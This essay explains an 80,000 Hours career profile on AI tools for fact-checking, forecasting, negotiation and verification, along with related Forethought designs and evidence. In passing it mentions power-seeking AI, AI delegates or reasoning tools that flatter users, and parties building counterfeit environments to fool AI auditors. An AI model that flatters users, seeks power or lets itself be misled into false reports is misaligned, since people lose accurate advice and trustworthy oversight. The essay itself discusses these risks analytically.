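# 80,000 Hours on using AI to improve societal decision-making

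## What the profile is and what it claims

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where effort and money help others most. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and gives free one-to-one advice. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that in 2024 it had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors, costs of roughly $10.4 million and 6.6 million website visits. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said it was one of the things that mattered in getting them involved. A favourable rating from 80,000 Hours can therefore change how many people enter a small field.

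Since April 2025 the organisation has concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its focus as "existential-scale" problems from advanced AI, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Its examples are AI systems that seek power against human wishes, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes easier to create.

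A problem profile is an article in which 80,000 Hours assesses how much good a person could do by working on a problem. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness, and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). The organisation says it is pretty sure that its ranking is wrong in at least some ways.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* is one of these profiles. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote it, and it went online on 17 September 2025, according to the listing in 80,000 Hours' audio feed, *Narrations*. It covers AI tools that could help societies establish facts, foresee events, and reach and keep agreements.

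80,000 Hours rates the issue "Sometimes recommended", which means that the organisation would love to see more people working on it, but a given reader might do even more good in one of its top priority areas. The site's menu lists the topic under "Emerging priorities", next to space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI are in a separate group, "Core problems". A second label, "Medium-depth", describes how thoroughly the organisation has investigated the subject. Unlike some other profiles, this one doesn't rate scale, neglectedness and solvability separately, so a reader has to infer from the text what keeps the rating down.

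The prose is clear enough about that. The field is immature, nobody is sure which work will prove useful, and some of it could do harm. There are also few jobs to apply for, so people may have to start their own projects. 80,000 Hours accordingly guesses that "a few hundred" particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should take up the work at this stage, and that they could prepare the ground for others if it goes well. The people it has in mind cope well with ambiguity and have strong judgement about which projects to put first. (In the summary the few hundred sound like a total. Further down, and in the announcement that Zershaaneh Qureshi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they are people to add to those already at work. With so few in the field in 2025, the difference was small.)

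### The argument in four claims

Qureshi's case comes down to four claims:

1. Advanced AI will raise the stakes of society's decisions and shorten the time for making them.
2. AI tools could make those decisions better.
3. People who set out to do so can make the tools arrive sooner.
4. The tools will, on the whole, do more good than harm.

The career advice depends on all of these claims. For example, if nobody can make the tools arrive sooner, they may be very useful and still give no one a reason to change jobs.

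Qureshi (2025) introduces the stakes with examples of ordinary human failure. Institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19 and rushed into wars that all sides later regretted. In some of these cases people had the facts wrong or did not see what was coming, while in others they knew about the problem but failed to act on it together. A footnote cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war when a less damaging settlement exists because they have trouble sharing information or making credible commitments.

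Advanced AI would add new decisions to this record. Qureshi mentions a population of highly capable artificial agents whose goals may differ from ours, and an economy in which AI does most or all of the work that drives growth. AI systems might also invent weapons faster than anyone can study the risks, and states might come into conflict over who controls the technology. The time pressure comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. At that rate, a government would have six months to settle a question that it would once have had five years to settle.

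Qureshi expects AI to help with a difficulty that AI creates because AI systems can take in far more information than people can, process it much faster, and practise a single task millions of times. They had already beaten the best human players at Go, and the "deep research" products of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could turn a mass of documents into a coherent report. Qureshi infers that tools that seriously improve human decisions are within reach, and that developers might be able to build some of them with the technology of 2025.

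Qureshi considers two groups of tools especially promising. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or what is likely to happen. The examples are AI fact-checkers, AI forecasting systems that could also estimate a policy's effects before a government adopts it, and, more speculatively, tools for reasoning about ethical questions. Coordination tools help groups with different interests reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator might try out a vast number of possible deals before proposing one, and an AI verification system might monitor whether the parties are honouring a deal. Qureshi also includes structured transparency, which lets one party check a specific fact about another, such as whether it is building a dangerous weapon, without seeing everything else. The two groups match the two sorts of failure at the start of the argument, being wrong about the world and being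 unable to act together.

The claim about timing rests on a gap between what is possible and what people have built. In 2025 only a handful of projects were working on such tools, while companies were investing billions in general-purpose AI agents. Products also tend to arrive well after the technology that makes them possible. Qureshi gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but vaccines against COVID-19 came only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Shortening such a lag by even a few months could matter. If good verification tools exist shortly before AI developers build a dangerous system, rivals may be able to agree on safety commitments in time, but the same commitments may be useless if the tools come shortly after.

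This is a case of differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they address. The profile focuses on speeding up protective technologies rather than slowing dangerous ones. Qureshi sees room for both, but thinks speeding up may be easier, because slowing down requires the agreement of officials or companies, whereas anyone can decide to build a tool. The research organisation Forethought uses a narrower term for this approach, "differential application development", in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The term covers speeding up particular uses of AI, as opposed to changing the design of the underlying models.

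The claim about timing also implies that a career in the field should be measured by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if you do the work and what would happen if you didn't. Suppose a team releases a good forecasting tool in March, and a company would otherwise have released an equally good one in September. The team's counterfactual impact is six months of having the tool, plus whatever follows from those six months, rather than the tool's whole value. Qureshi accepts this measure and therefore puts a lot of weight on small gains in time.

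Qureshi judges whether these tools would do more good than harm by what the profile calls a rule of thumb, that helping people understand the world and cooperate is usually good for humanity. The rule assumes that people mostly mean well, and Qureshi guesses that truly malicious people are not that common. On this view, most harmful decisions, such as a company polluting a river or a government starting a needless war, come from misunderstanding a situation, not foreseeing consequences, or missing a solution that would have been better for everyone. Better tools would help correct these failures. A footnote adds the researcher Eric Drexler's idea that people who expect AI to make everyone much richer have more reason to cooperate and less reason to fight over shares.

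80,000 Hours says this is generally true but has exceptions, and advises anyone planning a tool to consider how people could misuse that particular tool. The profile also responds to the worry that such work might speed up the development of dangerous AI. The last of the four claims is the most openly speculative, and 80,000 Hours calls it one of the key reasons for its enthusiasm.

### Where the argument comes from

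80,000 Hours was interested in improving decisions long before it was interested in AI tools for making them. In 2017 it published a profile by Jess Whittlestone on improving decision-making in important institutions. The announcement, *New problem profile* (2017), opens with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The intelligence community had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, though it could as easily have meant a 70 or 80% chance. The case for working on such failures was that governments that reason better can handle many problems better, including problems nobody has noticed yet. Moss, Clayton and Green later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the 2017 profile placed the area "among the most pressing problems to work on".

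A later version is still online as 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*. It is rated "Recommended", higher than the newer AI profile, based on a shallower investigation. It covers forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, structured methods for group judgement, and reforms to companies and governments. It discusses AI mostly as something institutions need to make decisions about, and rarely as an aid to making them. It raises similar doubts to the AI profile: people in the field disagree about what is best to work on, and the market might do some of this work anyway.

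AI entered as a tool in May 2024, when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote a blog post about a business idea from a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. He proposed founding organisations that use AI to improve forecasting and judgement, because the arrival of powerful AI will force people to answer very hard questions quickly, such as how likely it is that a given system is not aligned with human intentions. Todd liked that such a product would improve as AI does, so it could help more as the danger grows. A company could start with paying customers in finance to build up money and credibility. It could also offer political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using it when they suddenly faced a big decision about AI regulation. Todd called the post an invitation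 to explore the space and named only a few existing projects. The post deals with knowledge and decisions, and does not discuss negotiation between rivals or checking that they keep their word.

The profile draws extensively on Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, published on 14 March 2025, according to its acknowledgements. The paper contains the epistemic and coordination groups of tools, as well as the argument that a small gain in time could put a protective capability ahead of a dangerous one. Vaintrob also gave input on the profile, and 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the organisations whose advice it draws on when it compares problems. So where the two organisations agree, their judgements are not independent.

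Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three clusters, one for each step in dealing with a threat. Epistemic applications help people see which challenges are coming and what might be done about them. Coordination-enabling applications help them agree on a course of action. Risk-targeted applications help them carry it out against a specific danger. They include AI systems that do AI safety research, tools that protect AI models from theft, and monitoring that detects a dangerous virus early enough to contain it.

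80,000 Hours keeps the first two clusters and leaves out the risk-targeted one. It explains in a footnote that a system for detecting pathogens may be extremely valuable but does not make human decisions better in general. The organisation is excited about such tools and discusses some of them in its profiles on power-seeking AI and on pandemics. It is less enthusiastic about AI for healthcare and education, where companies already have more incentive to invest and where it sees less potential to avert an existential catastrophe. Because the profile leaves out the risk-targeted cluster, its "Sometimes recommended" rating does not apply to automating AI safety research. The omission also complicates any comparison of numbers, since Forethought's more optimistic view of how many people should join covers all three clusters together.

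Between Forethought's paper and the profile, 80,000 Hours reorganised its list of problems. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, from June 2025, explains why it removed "meta" problems, which are approaches that improve our ability to solve other problems. These included institutional decision-making, building effective altruism and research into global priorities. The organisation still thought these topics very important and left the articles online, but it had always found them hard to rank against the problems they were meant to help solve. In the same revision, it widened its coverage of dangers from AI.

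Three months later, better decision-making returned in the form of AI tools, and it is now on the main list. By the June definition, these tools also look like a meta problem, since they are meant to help people deal with other problems. The old difficulty of ranking presumably remains, and may be one more reason to treat the profile's position on the list as approximate.

80,000 Hours has changed the text very little since then. The version online in June 2026 was nearly word for word the same as the audio Qureshi recorded in November 2025, and there is no sign of a later revision. In August 2026, Qureshi's author page still listed the profile under September 2025, with no update. In September 2026, the menu on *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still included the topic among the emerging priorities. The remarks about what AI can do and how few people are building these tools are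 therefore more than a year old.

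## Choosing a tool: what each kind does and how well it works now

Evidence has advanced fastest for fact-checking and forecasting, two of the profile's six examples. AI systems now write a large share of the fact-checks on X (formerly Twitter) and forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. For moral reasoning, negotiation, verification and structured transparency, advocates still rely mostly on designs. The most concrete designs are in a Forethought series that *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces.

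### Fact-checking

80,000 Hours wants AI fact-checkers because political disagreements often come down to disputed facts and misinformation spreads easily online. Community Notes, a feature of X, is the version with the most evidence behind it. Volunteers write short, sourced notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, anyone has been able to apply to run an AI program that proposes notes, but humans still rate them.

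Miller, Baxter and colleagues built the largest of these programs at SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The program collects posts that users have questioned and estimates which could earn a published note. Two AI models search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes. Other models reject drafts that look unhelpful, badly sourced or similar to past failures. After submitting a note, the program monitors its ratings and withdraws it if it is doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

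In June 2026 the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the published ones, while receiving only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no proposal from a human and 30% had none from an AI, so humans and AI seem to write about partly different posts. Most of the program's proposals are not published, which is also true of human writers' proposals. Across its four main feeds of posts, between 8 and 11% of the posts it wrote on had one of its notes published.

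In an outside test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. Politically centrist raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

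Even so, X published a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, 13% compared with 18%. Li and Bakker think timing explains much of this. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better. By June 2026 the delay was less of a problem, at least for SpaceXAI's program, which submitted its note first on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer.

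These studies measure approval across the political divide, which is only a proxy for truth. If both sides share a mistaken belief, a note that corrects it may never appear. The proxy has done well where researchers have checked it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, though that was before X allowed AI writers. Li and Bakker's AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where there are authoritative sources to cite, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

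Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) would extend such notes to the whole internet. One AI model would predict which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful, another would write them, and a browser would show them next to the text. Forethought estimates a cost of roughly 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length text, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. A more ambitious tool would mark every misleading sentence as you read, and could cost from a dollar to hundreds of dollars per hour of reading.

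Another design, a reliability tracker, would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check each one against the sources or against what happened, and publish the person's score for each type. Forethought considers this more or less feasible already and says early prototypes exist. It expects that getting people to use and trust the scores will be harder.

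### Forecasting

An AI forecaster works much like a diligent human forecaster, but faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the system built by the company Cassi AI breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on each, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

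ForecastBench, the institute's own test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. By July, entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above them.

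Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the dispute, disagrees with the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating, although teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

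Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots has scored against a team of professionals. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

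| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

So the gap nearly closed within a year. But the choice of bot matters a lot, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Even the best bot scored lower than four of the ten professionals.

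It is harder to tell whether AI systems produce their own forecasts or copy prediction markets. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for some questions. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was given. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that as of August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't beaten it either, so this hardly shows that humans are better. Whether AI systems depend on market prices matters for policy because there will rarely be one for a minister's question about a planned reform.

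Ministers also tend to ask conditional questions, about what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in November 2026, and were preparing a better test.

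An accurate conditional forecast may not tell a government what its policy would cause. Suppose an opposition party tends to win when the economy is already failing. Then "if the opposition wins, the economy will probably be bad" can be a correct forecast even if the opposition doesn't harm the economy. To measure whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. 80,000 Hours hopes forecasting systems will estimate the effects of policies, but this kind of forecast has the least evidence behind it.

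Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and by November it had solved one. Alexander says top humans and AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. This is a problem for anyone who wants these tools mainly to prepare for AGI.

### Moral reasoning

80,000 Hours cites no trial of tools that help people reason about ethics, the most speculative of its epistemic examples. The closest design in Forethought's series is "reflection scaffolding", which Forethought describes as a Socratic coach that would help you understand yourself better and work through a tricky situation.

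Such a tool is hard to test because, unlike an election forecast, its results can't be checked against a known outcome. A person who leaves a conversation with firmer moral views may have reasoned well or may just have enjoyed being agreed with. One can at least test for flattery. Forethought suggests giving an AI system the same scenario twice, changing only the views the user seems to hold, and measuring whether its answer changes with them. A tool that fails this test is unfit for the job, though passing doesn't show that it is wise.

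### Negotiation

AI negotiators address a different problem, in which people fail to find a deal they would all prefer. James Fearon, whom 80,000 Hours cites, explains many wars as failures of this kind, caused by trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments.

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B both want a territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. A believes it has an 85% chance of winning. War is then worth 85 − 10 = 75 to A, so A demands at least 75. B puts A's chance at 60%, which makes war worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B concedes at most 70, and no deal is acceptable to both. If both put A's chance at 70%, A needs only 60 and B will concede up to 80, so any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is better than war for both.

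A deal is possible whenever A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by no more than 20 points, which is the combined cost of the war as a share of the prize. The estimates of 85% and 60% are 25 points apart, so a forecasting tool that brought them 5 points closer would be just enough to make a deal possible. The shared forecast doesn't have to be right. If both sides wrongly believed that A had a 50% chance, they could still agree on any split that gave A between 40% and 60% of the prize. But both sides have to believe the forecast, and getting them to do so is difficult.

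Suppose A privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning but says 85%. It can then hold out for at least 75 and hope to get it. B knows A has this reason to exaggerate, so it may disbelieve A even when A is telling the truth. A could prove its strength by revealing its war plans, but that might help B counter them.

The design in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* deals with part of this. Each side has an AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks the person or government it represents about priorities. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which can hear secrets from both sides without passing them on. The mediator searches for deals that both sides would accept and sends proposals back for approval. In the example, A could show the mediator its plans, and B would see only a proposed split.

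A could still lie to the mediator. Forethought acknowledges mathematical results showing that this temptation can't be removed completely without giving up many good deals. It hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile, or at least to make it hard to tell when lying would be worthwhile. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes talks doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests rather than please the principal. Its suggestions for a first pilot include deciding the temperature of the office.

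In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, Samuele Marro describes a project in which two AI agents that did not trust each other negotiated contracts. The agents then wrote the terms as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. Marro calls such negotiation "surprisingly feasible" but gives no success rates or comparison with human negotiators, so it's hard to say how good the agents were.

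Mediation within a group looks easier than bargaining between rivals, and Forethought ranks it as the most achievable of its coordination tools. An AI system would privately interview 3 to 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and redraft a joint statement until it had broad support. The "Habermas Machine", a 2024 research system, did a version of this, and Forethought says participants found it valuable. Forethought is confident that a tool could do more now because language models have improved in the two years since, but it cites no newer trial.

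### Verification and structured transparency

Finding a deal isn't enough if either side can break it in secret. Suppose A and B agree that A has a 70% chance of winning a war. They settle on 70 for A and 30 for B, and both promise not to build new weapons. If B secretly built weapons that cut A's chance to 40%, B could reopen the bargaining, and A could then expect only 30 to 50. Fighting today is worth 60 to A, so if A is sure that B will cheat, A attacks now, even though both would have been better off with the deal.

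If cheating would leave A with about 40, the deal is worth more to A than war as long as the chance that B cheats is below one in three. Verification can lower that chance. It also helps an honest B, which can then prove that it is keeping the deal.

In Forethought's design, the two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of B's data and asks for anything that seems missing. Both sides receive a report with its conclusions and its view of whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The auditor's operators then delete the data. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It offers only "low-confidence guesses" about early uses, such as legal and financial audits, and reports no trial results. B would have good reason to build a counterfeit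 environment to mislead the auditor, and one project Forethought proposes is a system that tries to detect whether the environment it is looking at is real or counterfeit.

Even a perfect auditor could only report a breach, and the report would have to come early enough for A to respond. The auditor wouldn't help at all if B grew stronger without breaking any promise, for example because its economy was growing faster. Smart contracts can also enforce the terms, but only where the program controls what is at stake, so they can work for money held in escrow but not for a province.

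Structured transparency rests on the same idea. The profile's example is parties checking each other for dangerous weapons, while Forethought describes a version for democratic oversight. A public institution would regularly deposit its records in a secure system that no human can browse. AI would compare the records with the institution's public statements, investigate mismatches and pass the serious ones to human overseers. Forethought's example of the kind of failure this is meant to catch is the British Post Office scandal, in which the faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

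Forethought thinks AI can already do the core comparison fairly reliably. An institution that doctors its records would be much harder to check, and false alarms could harm innocent people. As a first step, Forethought suggests running the tool on old cases whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Someone could do this now without any institution's permission.

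### When leaders have reasons to ignore good advice

The case for all six tools rests on the claim that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, poor foresight or a failure to find a better deal. But the two countries could still go to war even if both knew that A's chance of winning was 70% and that a perfect auditor would catch any cheating. This would happen if A's leader bore none of the war's losses and expected fighting to help them stay in power, a benefit worth 15 to the leader personally. War would then be worth 70 + 15 = 85 to the leader, while B would concede at most 80, so no forecast or mediator could prevent the war.

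One could reasonably call this a coordination failure too, between A's leader and A's citizens, who suffer from the war and would prefer the deal. A better negotiator between A and B wouldn't fix that failure. The citizens need a way to see what their leader is doing and hold the leader accountable for it, which is closer to reliability tracking or democratic oversight.

Climate change, the profile's first example, supports the same point, since there were warnings for decades. Countries did have a coordination problem, because each gains when the others cut emissions. But politicians also had reason to avoid policies whose costs would come before the next election and whose benefits would come long after it.

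Alexander says it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. Bad incentives may be one reason, but a more hopeful explanation is that forecasts don't tell them enough. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that a single probability is of little use to someone who has to act, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Human forecasters are often too slow and expensive to explore all the alternatives, but AI could do it on demand. (de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.) If this is right, people will be willing to use better tools, but the tools won't help with a leader who understands the forecast and gains by ignoring it.

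Tools that change such a leader's incentives will meet resistance from the people they expose. Forethought expects unreliable public figures to attack the ratings and perhaps launch rival ones. It also expects institutions to resist giving overseers continuous access to their data, and such access would probably require new laws. It therefore recommends starting with oversight bodies that already have legal access and want better tools. One of its proposed pilots would help an American inspector general, who audits a government agency from within, check whether the agency had good reason to withhold documents from the public.

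## Deciding whether your work would make a difference

The most obvious reason not to build these tools is that companies will build them anyway. AI developers are racing to make models that reason well about everything, and a good forecasting or negotiation tool would find paying customers. 80,000 Hours partly accepts this argument. You will probably have less counterfactual impact if you work on something that companies already have reason to build.

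Events since September 2025 support the objection. Fact-checking and forecasting tools work best in late 2026, and companies such as SpaceXAI, Cassi AI and Google DeepMind built the leading examples. Anyone who quit a job to build a general-purpose forecaster when the profile came out would have been competing with several of these companies.

80,000 Hours replies that you could still make a tool arrive sooner. Even if a company overtakes you, your project may have attracted investment or produced knowledge that helps others reach the next milestone faster, which could bring forward the one after that. It adds that if you wait for the market, good tools might not arrive until AGI does, which may be too late to avoid a catastrophe.

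The other reply is that you can work on what the market neglects. Traders will pay for forecasts that help them trade, but there is much less money in forecasting other things, or in tools for reasoning about ethics. This reply has held up better than the first. It is still unclear whether AI can estimate a policy's effects, and verification and structured transparency exist mostly as designs. But a neglected tool isn't necessarily a good opportunity. Companies may have left it alone because it is too hard to build or because its intended users don't want it, and a charity would face the same problems.

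### What a head start is worth

Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important tool forward by decades. It thinks the possible speed-up may be only weeks or months for the most profitable or fashionable applications, but could be many months or even years for those that are less profitable or harder to envision.

A made-up example shows why a few months might matter. Suppose a verification tool protects against some danger, and without your help it would arrive anywhere from 12 months before the danger to 12 months after it, with all gaps equally likely. The tool would then have a 50% chance of arriving first without you. Bringing it forward by three months changes the order only if it would otherwise have been up to three months late. That covers 3 of the 24 months, or 12.5%, so the chance of having the tool in time rises from 50% to 62.5%.

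The figure falls if the head start shrinks. A team often starts with an early version, and only a later version protects anyone. If the team releases the early version three months ahead but companies partly catch up, the later version might arrive only one month sooner than it would have. The order then changes in 1 case out of 24, or about 4%. If the companies catch up completely, the figure is zero. If the early work speeds up the later work, as 80,000 Hours hopes, the gain might grow to six months and the figure to 25%.

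All of this assumes the project succeeds. A team with a one-in-five chance of gaining three months would change whether the tool or the danger comes first in 2.5% of cases, and the tool would still have to prevent the harm. That is a lot for a danger that could kill everyone, so the case for the work depends heavily on whether the gain that remains is closer to three months or to nothing.

Forethought describes several reasons your work could make no difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If not, a company that would have built something similar may spend its money elsewhere because of your work, and progress would then return to where it would have been unless you keep contributing. AI might later reproduce months of your work for almost nothing. Better models might also make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to an earlier generation of translation software.

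Forethought doesn't consider any of these fatal. The market might take a year or two to adjust, which is long enough if the danger comes within that time. You can also choose work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human participants or biological experiments. Or you can show that a tool is valuable so that companies invest in it. Forethought concludes that a speed-up can be worth pursuing if it comes at a crucial time or lasts reasonably long. Since nobody knows when the crucial time will be, it seems safer to aim for gains that last.

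### Choosing work that lasts

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden expected that a lot of work on short-run improvements to epistemic tools would stop mattering after a couple of years, and suggested two tests for avoiding such work.

The first is whether more computing power will solve the problem anyway. AI researchers use the term "bitter lesson" for the finding that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Finnveden therefore expects future forecasting systems to move freely between considerations instead of following a fixed series of steps. If so, elaborate pipelines like Cassi's may not keep their advantage for long.

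The second test is whether others with more money will do the work better. Finnveden would leave general improvements, such as AI agents that can handle longer tasks, to the companies that already have huge incentives to make them.

Automating the supply of forecasting questions is one project that passes both tests. One AI system would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, a second would forecast the answers, and a third would read the paper the next day and score the forecasts. More computing power would give the forecasting system more practice.

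Another is "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next. They could then test long-range forecasting methods without waiting years for the answers. This is hard because someone may have edited an old news article later and given away the outcome. The obvious way to get models with many cutoff dates is to train on text in chronological order, but a developer has to commit to that before an expensive training run, so somebody first needs to show on small models that it does no harm.

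Finnveden also wants experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. Such experiments could help with moral reasoning, which still has no good test.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) still lists models with strict historical cutoffs among the most useful investments for forecasting. Their inclusion two years later suggests that the market has not fully met this need, though such models may also just be hard to build.

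Work that fails these tests can still be useful as a demonstration. Finnveden wants AI companies and governments to see early what epistemic tools can do, so that they invest in them and prepare. A demonstration can achieve this even if the technique soon becomes obsolete or a richer competitor drives out the organisation that made it. Finnveden is only "somewhat" keen on this approach, because leaders may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is and take little notice of forecasting scores.

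### When AI does more of the research

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that the main obstacle to building these tools keeps changing. Two years earlier, it was model quality. Now Forethought is fairly confident that people could build a number of very useful tools with current models but haven't put in the effort. This is good news for someone who wants to build one, but it may not last. As AI takes over more of research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to produce strong tools quickly. Computing power, people's trust, and ways of checking whether a tool's answers are true would then be scarce.

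Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research in this way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

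The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

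Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Forethought thinks AI has become so good at programming partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. Forecasts of events in the near future are also easy to check, so faster AI research should improve forecasting quickly. Answers to moral or philosophical questions are harder to check, and tools for these questions could mislead people without anyone noticing.

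Suppose faster progress halves the gaps in the made-up example, so that the tool would by default arrive between 6 months before the danger and 6 months after. If your head start is still 3 months, it changes the order in 3 cases out of 12, or 25%. But if AI also lets companies catch up twice as fast, you may keep only a month and a half, and the figure is 12.5% again. So rapid progress makes a head start more valuable only if the head start comes from something AI can't easily speed up.

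Gathering data from people takes human time. Forethought suggests collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that AI can later learn from them. Winning over people with large computing budgets, such as the leaders of AI companies, major philanthropic funders and governments, also takes human time. Smaller organisations whose incentives are closer to the public interest could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may be cheaper than building their own. Where the main obstacle is that nobody uses a tool, Forethought would put early versions into use even if they aren't very good yet, though people may then keep trusting an early tool that doesn't deserve it.

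### Routes into the work

Between them, 80,000 Hours and Forethought suggest six broad kinds of work. Any of them could come to nothing, for different reasons.

| Kind of work | Example | What could cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools | A negotiation tool for users whom companies don't serve | A company or an AI system copies it |
| Datasets and benchmarks | A collection of past mistakes in forecasting or negotiation | AI learns to generate equally good data |
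| Scaffolding (software around a model that improves it at a task without retraining) | A program that makes a model search, forecast and review its reasoning | The next model does as well without it |
| Influence over computing power | Persuading an AI company to spend computing power on verification | Its leaders change their priorities |
| Adoption in institutions | Teaching officials to use a tool, or solving their privacy problems | The institution would have adopted it just as soon |
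| Preparing for a later role | Learning diplomacy, or joining a government agency | The crucial period comes before you are ready |

Of these, benchmarks seem an unusually good use of a small team's time. Forethought points out that a benchmark gives developers a target, and sometimes lets AI systems practise automatically, so it can redirect the efforts of people with far more money. Setting up a prize for better benchmarks might do even more. Scaffolding is the least likely to last, but it can still be worth building if the improvement comes during a critical period or helps people produce good data faster.

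Influence over computing power may matter most in the end, since computing power will increasingly determine which applications advance, but few people are in a position to have it. More people can help with adoption, and a civil servant who persuades an audit office to try a tool may achieve more than an engineer who builds another forecasting tool.

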